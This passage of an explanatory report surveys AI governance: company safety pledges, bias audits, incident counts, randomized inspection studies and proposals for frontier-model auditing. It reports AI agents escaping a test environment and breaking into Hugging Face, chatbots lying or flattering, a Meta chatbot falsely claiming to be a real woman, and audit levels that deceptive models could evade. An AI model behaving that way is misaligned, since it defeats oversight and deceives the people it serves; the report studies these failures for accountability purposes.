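Anthropic made a more specific promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. It would stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities. It never publicly invoked the pause, but the policy did affect the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic launched the model with stricter security and stronger safeguards against misuse because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. The policy required those measures for any model capable of giving such help.

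In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements alone. It promised instead to publish safety goals and regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases.

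Chris Painter of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had read a draft. He thought more openness about risk was useful, but saw the change as evidence that safety methods were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that, without firm thresholds, danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

Anthropic may be right about the effect of pausing alone, but competition was the main reason for making the promise. A company doesn't need a public commitment to pause when its rivals are pausing too, so a promise that lapses when they keep going offers little protection. The old version was also weak because Anthropic decided whether its own safety measures were good enough and could rewrite the policy at any time.

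Companies sometimes keep a promise even when it costs them business. The US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million, but it refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

### Meta's rules for chatbots

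Principles can also fail because a company's internal rules contradict them. In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from Meta's rules on what its chatbots could say, a document of more than 200 pages. The rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, give false medical information, and help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than White people. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

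Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It said the passages about children were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked. A US senator opened an investigation, and 44 state and territorial attorneys general warned AI companies that they would act if chatbots harmed children. By the end of the month, Meta had said it would train its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers.

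The extracts show what Meta allowed its chatbots to do, but not how often they did it. Reuters also reported that a 76-year-old man with impaired cognition died after falling while hurrying to meet a Meta chatbot that had assured him it was a real woman. The rules Reuters saw did not forbid chatbots from claiming to be real people.

At the time, Meta had published principles that included safety and accountability. It also had an ethicist and a detailed procedure that several departments had approved. All of these would count as progress in a survey of company practice, but the procedure officially approved harmful behaviour in writing. Meta changed the procedure only after someone showed it to a journalist.

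### What principles have achieved

Defenders of principles say that employees can hold their managers to them. In May 2024 about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations, arguing that such work violated its AI principles. When *Time* reported the letter that August, employees said they had received no meaningful response. Google withdrew the weapons pledge six months later. The employees could cite the principles but had no power to enforce them. The protesters of 2018 had no AI principles to cite but achieved more, because Google let the Maven contract expire. There were far more of them, and some had resigned.

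A second defence is that a public statement can support a legal claim for deception. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers. In December 2024 it acted against IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias. The FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for this, and the settlement bars it from making such claims without proper testing. The photo app Ever had told users that it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they agreed. The FTC alleged that the app used it on many users' photos without their agreement, and a 2021 settlement required the company to delete the algorithms it had built with users' photos.

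Both cases concerned specific claims about a product. No case based on a broad principle, such as a company's promise to be fair or responsible, appears to have succeeded, probably because nobody could prove exactly what the company had promised. This gives lawyers a reason to keep principles vague, since the precise, checkable commitments that Wang and colleagues recommend are also the most likely to get a company into legal trouble.

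The third defence, that principles can lay the basis for later law, has the best support. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission published ethics guidelines that called for human oversight, technical robustness and transparency. The AI Act refers to those guidelines and makes all three legal duties for high-risk systems, though most of these duties do not yet apply.

Several leading AI developers had voluntarily published frameworks describing how they would manage severe risks. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish such a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state's attorney general can now enforce these commitments, and a company can no longer avoid penalties by not publishing any. But each developer still writes its own framework and may weaken it later, as long as it publishes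 the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

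## Is there less harm where these instruments are used?

Some audits have led companies to fix or withdraw a system, and one helped bring about payments to people a system had harmed. These cases don't show how often audits have such effects or whether total harm has fallen.

### Face-analysis software

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. Their audit, Gender Shades, used photographs of members of African and European parliaments. All three products made the most mistakes with darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies the results in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018.

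For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Kairos and Amazon, which the original audit had not covered. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between a product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
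| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the audit's results, and the other two companies did so within about six months. Raji and Buolamwini think naming several competitors in the audit helped, because a company that did nothing would look worse once its rivals had improved.

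The contrast with Kairos and Amazon is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody had tested their products in 2017 and they may have been improving too. The change at the three audited companies is more convincing, because it was fast and mostly benefited the group the audit had highlighted. The error rate for lighter-skinned men, which was already very low, barely changed.

Lower error rates on this task may not have prevented much harm. A more serious danger is that police arrest someone because of a false match. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for White ones, depending on the algorithm. In June 2020 IBM left the face-recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. Those decisions matter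 more for wrongful arrests than the lower error rates do, but they followed nationwide protests over racial equality, so the audit was only part of the cause.

### Twitter's photo cropping

In 2018 Twitter began using AI to crop the photographs in people's timelines. The software predicted where a viewer would look first and centred the crop there. Before launch, staff tested it by putting two faces from different groups into one image and recording which face the software chose, 200 times for each pair of groups. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) said these tests had shown no racial or gender bias, but by then users had posted examples in which the software favoured White faces over Black ones.

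Twitter tested the software again on more pictures. An unbiased tool would choose each face half the time. *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reported a departure from this of 4% in favour of White people over Black people, and of 8% in favour of women over men. The original test was probably too small to detect the racial bias, because in 200 trials chance alone can move an even split by up to about seven percentage points either way.

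Twitter decided that people should crop their own pictures, and began showing standard photographs in full on phones. It made this change because of publicity, and dropping the feature probably cost the company little. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) also credits a contest in which Twitter invited outsiders to look for bias, but the company held the contest after making the change.

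### Dutch student grants

Students in the Netherlands can get about €200 a month more in grants if they live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, staff at DUO, the agency that pays the grants, used a simple scoring system to help decide which students to investigate for falsely claiming the larger grant. Students scored higher if they were younger, were in vocational education or lived near their parents. According to DutchNews.nl's *Students who faced discrimination by Duo to get compensation*, officials visited almost 27,000 students and accused nearly 10,000 of fraud.

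In June 2023, journalists reported that 97% of the 376 cases handled by a group of lawyers involved students from ethnic minorities. Students who hire lawyers may not be typical, so the figure did not prove the system was biased. DUO then gave auditors its records, and the national statistics office supplied totals by migration background.

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, reanalysed the 2014 data. They used software to group about 215,000 students into three clusters without using their migration backgrounds. In the cluster with the highest scores, DUO had labelled 50% of students high-risk, and an estimated 41% had a non-European migration background. In the lowest-scoring cluster, these figures were 3% and 10%. The scoring system did not use ethnicity, but vocational education and living near one's parents were partial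 proxies for it. The researchers could not measure how well the scores predicted fraud across all students, because DUO had manually checked only 3,179 of them.

The government apologised in 2024 and set aside €61 million to repay about 10,000 students. In 2026 it added an €80 million compensation scheme. About 12,000 students whom inspectors visited will get €500 each, and 10,000 who lost money or faced other sanctions will get €2,000 each. These payments come to about €26 million. Delta's *€2,000 in compensation for discrimination by DUO* reports that half of the €80 million is for running the scheme, which may last until 2030.

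Journalists exposed the problem, access to data let auditors measure it, and discrimination law made the state liable. But redress came up to 12 years after the harm. The AI Act might not have helped, because DUO's software only followed fixed rules.

Verma and colleagues present all three cases as successes. They also point out that when an audit before launch works, the company usually fixes the fault and the public never hears about it. The well-known cases therefore don't include many of the successes, or the audits that companies ignored. Amsterdam's Smart Check is unusual because outsiders could see that a pilot led the city to abandon the system.

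### What incident counts can't show

An AI incident is a reported event in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. According to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. The share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11% over the same period. For three reasons, these figures don't show that the policies failed.

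- **People used AI more.** If use doubled while incidents rose 55%, the number of incidents per use fell by about 22%.
- **Reporting changes.** The database depends heavily on news coverage, so the count rises when journalists take more interest in AI. It can also count an error that hurt one person and a scandal that hurt thousands as one incident each.
- **There is no comparison group.** Nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without the policies. Some companies may have adopted them because incidents were increasing.

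A fall in the count would be just as hard to interpret.

### Incidents compared with legal duties

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) selected 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 and checked them against nine provisions of the AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary American AI risk management framework. Their software searched the incident reports for relevant words. For example, "recall" or "shutdown" suggested that a company had withdrawn a system.

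In 77.1% of incidents, the researchers found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires once a high-risk system is on the market. In 99.6%, they found no evidence of a data protection impact assessment, which EU law requires for risky uses of personal data. Companies had recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of cases, but usually after the harm and under outside pressure.

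These percentages describe the public record, which may differ greatly from what companies did. Impact assessments are often private, so a news story would rarely mention one. The AI Act's monitoring duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply, so the companies could not have broken them. Mumtaz and colleagues did not check their automated coding against legal experts' judgments.

The researchers rated 87.5% of the 24 incidents that companies detected through their own monitoring as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the other incidents. But the comparison is partly circular, because the researchers used how an incident came to light as evidence of whether the company was monitoring. They acknowledge that the group is small and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways.

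The study also covers only systems that went wrong. Even if 77% of the companies involved really had no monitoring, that would not suggest that monitoring prevents harm unless monitoring was more common among companies without incidents.

### Incidents compared with warnings to investors

Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about important risks, including those from AI. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) investigated whether these companies disclose the kinds of harm their AI causes. They collected 9,001 incidents from three databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Two language models sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk. One model coded all the material, and its labels closely matched a person's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed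 reports before and after the incident.

In half of these cases (950), no company involved disclosed that type of risk at either time. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

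Companies have warned about more kinds of harm, but recorded incidents have kept increasing. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But the number of these incidents stayed at roughly 25 to 35 a quarter, while the number involving a disclosed type of risk rose from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70.

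The study has other limits. It leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. A match shows only that a company mentioned a type of risk, and the warning may have been vague. Omitting a risk may also be legal, because a harm that is serious for its victims may be too small to matter to investors in a company as large as Alphabet.

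Allmendinger and colleagues mention some companies that acted after an incident. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its self-driving cars after an accident in 2023. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Pressure from regulators, courts or the press came before these actions, which supports the view that liability and firm legal duties prevent harm. But Allmendinger and colleagues also cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, so disclosure may work when the law requires specific facts.

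### EY's survey of executives

The consulting firm EY has argued that companies can reduce their losses from AI by building responsible-AI practices into their operations. In August and September 2025 it surveyed 975 executives at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Insurance Journal reports that 99% of the companies had lost money because of AI-related risks, about $4.4 million on average. Companies that monitored their AI in real time were 34% more likely to report improved revenue growth and 65% more likely to report improved cost savings. These comparisons concern revenue and savings, so they don't show that monitoring reduced losses.

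The survey's figures also don't show that monitoring caused the gains. A well-managed company may both monitor its AI and grow faster, and a company with rising revenue can better afford monitoring. Companies that monitor more may even report larger losses, because they notice more of them. Executives reported the figures to a firm that sells advice on managing AI, and on average only 12% of them could identify the right controls for five AI risks. The survey also counts companies' losses, which can be very different from harm to the public. For example, an employer may lose nothing when its software wrongly rejects an applicant who never finds out.

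### Workplace inspections chosen by lottery

Research on workplace safety shows that better evidence is possible. Regulators often inspect workplaces that have just had an accident. These workplaces tend to be more dangerous than others, which can make inspections look useless. But their injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, which can make inspections look effective even if they do nothing.

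From 1996 to 2006, California's safety regulator avoided this problem by randomly choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms in the same industries and regions. They counted injuries using workers' compensation claims. Firms' own safety logs would have been misleading because inspectors often make firms keep fuller records, so recorded injuries can rise even as real injuries fall. A law that makes companies report AI incidents could have the same effect.

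Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of compensation claims by 26%. The researchers found no significant effect on jobs, sales or firms' survival, though the sales estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 8%. The US Department of Labor rated the evidence as moderate because the researchers did not know which firms had been in the lottery but were not picked for inspection, so they had to choose similar firms for comparison.

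A later study of a federal programme did include the workplaces not chosen in the lottery. It covered 13,251 workplaces, and Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3%. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if inspections had no effect. The 3% figure understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors never visited about a fifth of the chosen workplaces and did visit some of the others. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection in the programme reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years.

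These results support inspections by a regulator that can impose fines, but they are much weaker evidence for audits that companies buy for themselves. Levine (2012) made a similar point in testimony to Congress about a voluntary safety programme whose members had unusually few injuries. A low injury rate was a condition of joining, so the members' good record did not show that the programme worked. Companies that volunteer for AI audits may also have been safer from the start.

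### How to test AI audits

No comparable study of AI audits appears to exist. A city could run one for hiring software if it had a register of the tools in use, which New York lacks. It would pick tools to audit at random, then compare what happened to applicants at employers using audited and unaudited tools. The city should randomize by product rather than by employer, because many employers may share one product. If a vendor fixed its product for everyone after one employer's audit, a comparison between employers would show no benefit even if the audit had helped.

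Measuring harm would be harder than in the workplace studies. Injured workers know they are hurt and have a reason to claim compensation, but applicants rarely know that software wrongly rejected them. For tools that read CVs, researchers could send employers matched fictitious applications. For games like pymetrics's, they would need real applicants' results and some measure of how well people later did the job. They should also track who gets hired, not just whom the tools recommend. They should keep every tool picked in the lottery in the results, even if its vendor refused the audit, because dropping the refusals could make audits look more effective than they are.

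The study would have to be large. If 10.6% of positions show adverse impact against Black applicants, as at pymetrics, researchers would need about 400 positions with audited tools and 400 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that rate by half. To detect a fall by a quarter, they would need about 1,900 of each. Both numbers would be higher in practice because positions that use the same vendor's software tend to have similar results.

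The city could also use a lottery to test which kind of audit works. It could audit some vendors privately, publish the audit results of others, and let a regulator order changes at the rest. If harm fell only where the regulator had that power, that would be a reason to prefer legal duties to better auditing alone. Researchers in India have already tested different ways of choosing and paying auditors in an experiment.

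Regulators can rarely inspect everything, which weakens the objection to leaving some tools unaudited for the sake of research. American safety agencies, for example, inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*). A city that planned to audit every tool could use the lottery to decide which to audit first. In the EU, the strict duties for all the listed high-risk uses will start on the same day, which leaves no natural comparison group, but national authorities could still choose some of the systems they inspect at random.

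Such a study would miss some of the benefit if vendors fixed their tools because they feared being chosen next. It would also be little help with the most capable AI models, because only a few companies build them and the catastrophes people most fear have not happened, so there is no harm to count. Researchers could instead plant faults in test versions of a model and see how many the auditors find.

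## Design changes meant to make them effective

No trial has shown which kind of AI audit reduces harm, so reformers mostly start from known faults and borrow ideas from other industries. Employers can hide audits or never commission them. Companies choose and pay their own auditors, who often see too little of the system or test the wrong thing, and a bad result need not have consequences. Most proposals fix only one of these faults.

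### Making audits easy to find

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over about 18 months searching for New York's bias audits. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the last one, which erased the old results. One report vanished before the researchers had saved a proper copy. They make ten recommendations for future laws:

1. Employers send every audit to the enforcement agency, which publishes them all in one place.
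2. Old audits stay online when new ones appear.
3. Audits follow a standard format that computers can read, and identify the tool, its version and the dates of the data.
4. Auditors check more groups, for example by age, disability and pregnancy.
5. Auditors get deeper access to the system.
6. Auditors calculate how far missing data on race and sex could change the results.
7. Auditors explain how they combined their data, and report gaps at every cut-off score instead of only at the median.
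8. Auditors follow published guidelines when they declare an overall verdict.
9. The report explains who at the company reviewed the results and how it decides what to change.
10. The agency visibly enforces the law, and employers register an audit before they start using a tool.

The last recommendation would probably change the most. New York's enforcers checked only employers that had published something, because they had no list of the others. If employers had to register tools before using them, an inspector who found a tool in use could check the register to see whether the employer had broken the law. But an employer that decided its tool wasn't covered still wouldn't register it. A law could narrow that gap by making employers list the tools they consider exempt, as the EU does for some systems.

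Nobody has tested whether a register increases compliance. Gerchick and colleagues point to similar existing registers, such as the Federal Audit Clearinghouse, which collects audits of organisations that spend federal grants. They don't estimate the cost, but filing a finished report costs much less than producing it. A more serious objection is that a public register helps rejected applicants sue, so it gives employers another reason to argue that the law doesn't cover them. Confidential filing would reduce this problem, but applicants would then have to trust the regulator to act.

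Gerchick and colleagues expect that making all ten changes would still not be enough. The changes do not include, for example, a way to stop companies from trying several auditors until one gives the answer they want.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat addressed that problem. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to hire an auditor, who measures their air and water pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The factories chose their auditors and typically paid them about 24,000 rupees, less than the estimated cost of taking and analysing the samples. This suggests that auditors were making up some of the readings.

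For Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the regulator let researchers change the rules for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The changes lasted two years and had four parts:

- **Assignment.** A lottery matched auditors to factories, so a factory could not look for a lenient one.
- **Payment.** A central fund paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
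- **Re-checks.** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning the factories.
- **Bonuses.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of the readings that researchers re-checked falsely showed a factory to be within the legal limit. The new rules reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement came mainly from the incentives, not from recruiting more honest firms.

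About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Water pollution was 0.30 lower, while the difference in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few very dirty factories account for part of the result. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the overall effect to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

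The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Factories just over the limit had little reason to improve, because the regulator rarely punished them severely. It threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases with readings up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases with readings over ten times the limit. The factories that cleaned up were those most likely to face severe penalties. Honest audits seem to have reduced pollution because factories knew the regulator acted on the worst results.

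Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, using software to make the assignments, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, a research network to which the researchers belong. J-PAL also describes a 28% fall in air and water pollution, which makes the effect sound broader than the experiment showed.

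A city could copy most of this for hiring software. It could charge employers a fixed fee, assign auditors by lottery, and have a second auditor recalculate some of the impact ratios from the original records. The recalculations would probably catch auditors who used random scores or the wrong benchmark group, as some did in New York. Bias audits are mostly standard calculations, so many firms could do them.

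Three difficulties would remain. First, an accurate impact ratio can still miss the harm, whereas a reading from a factory's waste pipe measures the pollution itself. Second, independent auditors don't fix gaps in coverage. About three in ten of Gujarat's factories filed no audit under either set of rules. Third, the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so a legislature that copied only one part could not count on the same effect. Higher pay without re-checks, for instance, might just mean paying dishonest auditors more. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the bonuses began, which is some evidence that the bonuses mattered.

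Assigning auditors by lottery is harder for the most advanced AI models, because few organisations have the skills to audit them. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complex industries an auditor could keep the same client for several years, as long as the client doesn't choose the auditor.

### How much access auditors need

Auditors usually ask for more access to a model, and companies usually refuse to protect trade secrets and personal data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much difference access makes. They trained small programs, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks, and varied each probe's access, data and compute. Access ranged from the model's final answers to its hidden layers, the intermediate calculations that lead to an answer. Data was the number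 of questions and answers the probe could use, and compute was the size of the probe.

| Audit task | Models audited | Most useful resource | Effect of seeing inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small models | More data and a larger probe | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detect when a company passes off the answer to a different question | 1,500 small models | Access | Score rose from 0.50 to about 0.69 |
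| Detect lies by a chatbot | Four large language models | Access to one hidden layer | Score rose by about 0.13 |

The score in the last two rows is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen fake or lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

For the first task, which is closest to a bias audit, more data reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. This is as expected, since the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, and the answers already contain the information needed to estimate it. If a vendor won't reveal how its hiring software works, an auditor may be able to accept more test queries instead.

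More data can also partly make up for less access to a model when an auditor is looking for lies. With 3,000 conversations but no view of the hidden layers, the probes scored 0.90. With one hidden layer, they scored 0.92 on 100 conversations and 0.98 on 3,000. But these scores are for the kind of lie the researchers had trained the probes on. On new kinds of lie, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with the most data and access, and for some kinds extra access made the probes worse. A right to inspect a model's internals therefore doesn't guarantee that auditors will recognise a form of deception they haven't seen before.

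In the second task, probes that used only final answers could not detect whether the company was cheating, however many answers they had. An auditor who is given only final answers therefore has to trust the company being audited.

These results are a first estimate. The small models used artificial data with only five inputs, and some of the published charts show the best of 64 attempts, which makes the probes look more effective than they usually are. Better auditing methods might achieve more with the same resources. For hiring software, test queries can show how a model treats invented applicants, but auditors still need employers' records to learn what happened to real ones. Vendors often refuse to share these records too, so a law that requires access should cover records as well as models.

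### Testing the right thing

An independent auditor with full access can still test the wrong thing. One proposed remedy is to test each use of a tool separately, at the cut-off score the employer uses. The pymetrics records are good evidence for this, because dozens of positions had adverse impact that was not visible in the combined figures. The extra calculations take little work once an auditor has the records.

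The main objection to testing each position separately is that many attract too few applicants for a reliable result. If a tool passes 50% of men and 40% of women, an auditor would need about 390 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant gap. Auditors could test positions with many applicants individually and group those with few applicants if they use the same model and cut-off. They could also publish the number of positions with adverse impact next to the overall average, because the average can hide adverse impact in individual positions.

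Another remedy is to examine the system's objective. Ragnedda and Ruiu call for audits to include a "power test" as well as a fairness score. The health-care software described earlier shows why, since it predicted patients' costs instead of their health. An auditor could compare what a system predicts with a separate measure of what it is meant to assess, such as chronic illness for a hospital system or later job performance for a hiring system.

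Changing the target in the health-care case removed most of the disparity in the developer's data, a much larger improvement than most audits can report. But checking the target requires data that organisations may not have. An employer, for example, never finds out how well the people it rejected would have done the job. The choice of target is also often political. An auditor can measure how often Amsterdam's welfare model flags the wrong people, but elected officials should decide whether to use such a model. The auditor can help by stating the target in plain words and showing who would gain or lose under the alternatives.

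The third remedy is to keep checking after release. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that every audit list the conditions under which its findings hold, and that the findings lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as a company's management. A new release or serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor the model's behaviour for changes.

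The case for monitoring systems in use is strong, because the bias in Amsterdam's system returned only with new applicants and OpenAI withdrew its flattering chatbot only after release. The EU will require providers of high-risk systems to do this monitoring, starting in December 2027 for listed uses. For chatbots, the best objection is privacy. Someone has to analyse a lonely user's most intimate conversations to learn whether a chatbot is making that person more dependent over several months. Volunteers could agree to share theirs, but they might not be typical of the users at greatest risk.

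### What happens after a bad result

New York's law requires an audit but doesn't require anyone to act on the results. Other laws have more consequences, though none of the three in the table covers everything.

| Law | Required result | Power to stop a system | Incident reports | Help for people harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's Local Law 144 | None | None based on audit results | None | None under this law, though discrimination law still applies |
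| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Provider sets thresholds in advance | Authorities can order withdrawal or recall | Serious incidents | Complaints, and explanations of some decisions, but no compensation |
| California's SB 53, on the largest AI developers | None | None; the state can seek fines | Narrowly defined critical incidents | None |

**Pass marks.** A law could ban any tool with an impact ratio below 0.8. The rule would be simple to enforce, but it would ban some fair tools. If 100 men and 100 women apply and a tool gives each of them a 50% chance of passing, the ratio will fall below 0.8 by chance about 12% of the time. Vendors would also adjust their models to pass the official test, as pymetrics did with its own test group, and the adjusted models might still treat real applicants unequally. In the United States, a fixed ratio would also face the Justice Department's objection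 that such rules push employers to make decisions based on race.

A more defensible rule would require an employer whose tool has a low ratio to investigate, then either change the tool or show that it predicts job performance and that no fairer tool works as well. This resembles the existing test for unintentional discrimination, but it would apply even if no one sued.

**Power to halt use.** The British Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a regulator that can take AI systems off the market. In Gujarat, only the factories most exposed to severe penalties cleaned up much, which supports giving regulators serious powers. Officials might stop a useful system by mistake. A fast appeal would limit the damage, and so would letting officials suspend one use of a system, such as ranking job applicants, without banning the whole product.

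**Incident reporting.** Reports can reveal harm that an audit missed, but only if the law defines incidents broadly enough. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues note that this did not trigger SB 53's reporting duty. The law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and it excludes what a model does during an evaluation. A broader duty would produce more trivial reports and take up more of regulators' time, but the medical-device recalls described earlier show how useful broad reporting can be.

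**Redress.** Compensation helps people who have already been harmed and gives companies a reason to prevent the next case. New EU product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, cover software that causes death, injury, property damage or loss of data. They don't cover rejection by a biased tool, so a rejected applicant would have to rely on discrimination law. Redress also depends on people knowing that a system harmed them. The Dutch students knew they had lost their grants, but most rejected applicants never learn that software was involved.

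### Four levels of audit for advanced models

Audits of the most advanced AI models raise additional problems, because a developer may know far more than any auditor and may have strong reasons to hide a fault. To address this, *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance. At each higher level, the auditor can take less of what the company says on trust.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors receive | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
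|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model and some internal information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the model's internals, safety records and staff interviews | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to models and any company process | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
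| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from computing hardware and surprise inspections | Completely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. As of January 2026, according to the paper, only level 1 was immediately achievable. Levels 3 and 4 still required research, and level 4 might one day let the United States and China verify each other's compliance with a safety agreement.

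The cost estimates are loose, but small compared with the billions that leading developers spend. A more worrying problem is that level 1 may sound more thorough than it is. The paper acknowledges that some other industries would not call such limited work an audit. Auditors would typically report that they saw no evidence of a danger during three weeks of testing. If the company then advertises its model as "independently audited", the public may assume that the audit established much more. The paper proposes that every report state its level, but HireVue's press release shows how easily a company can leave out the qualifications.

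The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how far practice is from the higher levels. According to Goyal and colleagues, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue only seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. The investigation involved more outside scrutiny than a company statement would have, but OpenAI still largely controlled what the public could learn.

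*Frontier AI Auditing* also addresses who should accredit auditors, who should pay them and who should see their results. It proposes accrediting auditors and creating a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The non-profit could take away an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Company boards and executives would receive full reports, as would regulators in some cases, and everyone else would see a shortened version.

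The paper is less firm about who pays auditors. It calls for urgent work on alternatives to having companies pay their own, but requires another source of money only from level 3. At level 2 it relies on disclosure, limits on how much an auditor can depend on one client, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. The Gujarat experiment suggests requiring independent payment below level 3 too, because its audits were short and cheap, and paying auditors from a central fund was part of the package that made them honest.

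The paper suggests that governments encourage developers to accept audits by requiring them when buying AI and by settling whether insurance policies cover damage from AI. Both measures would reward companies that accept audits, but a developer that doesn't need government contracts could ignore the purchasing requirement.

### State audit laws of 2026

Several American states passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises four of these laws. The group campaigns for AI regulation and advised lawmakers on some of the bills, so it tends to present them favourably.

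| Law | What it does | Timing | Must developers have an audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires independent audits of frontier developers, with rules on keeping and publishing the results | Enacted in 2026; audits every year | Yes |
| California SB 813 | Sets up a voluntary framework for organisations that assess AI | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a state register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones from offering or conducting audits | Enacted in September 2026 | No |
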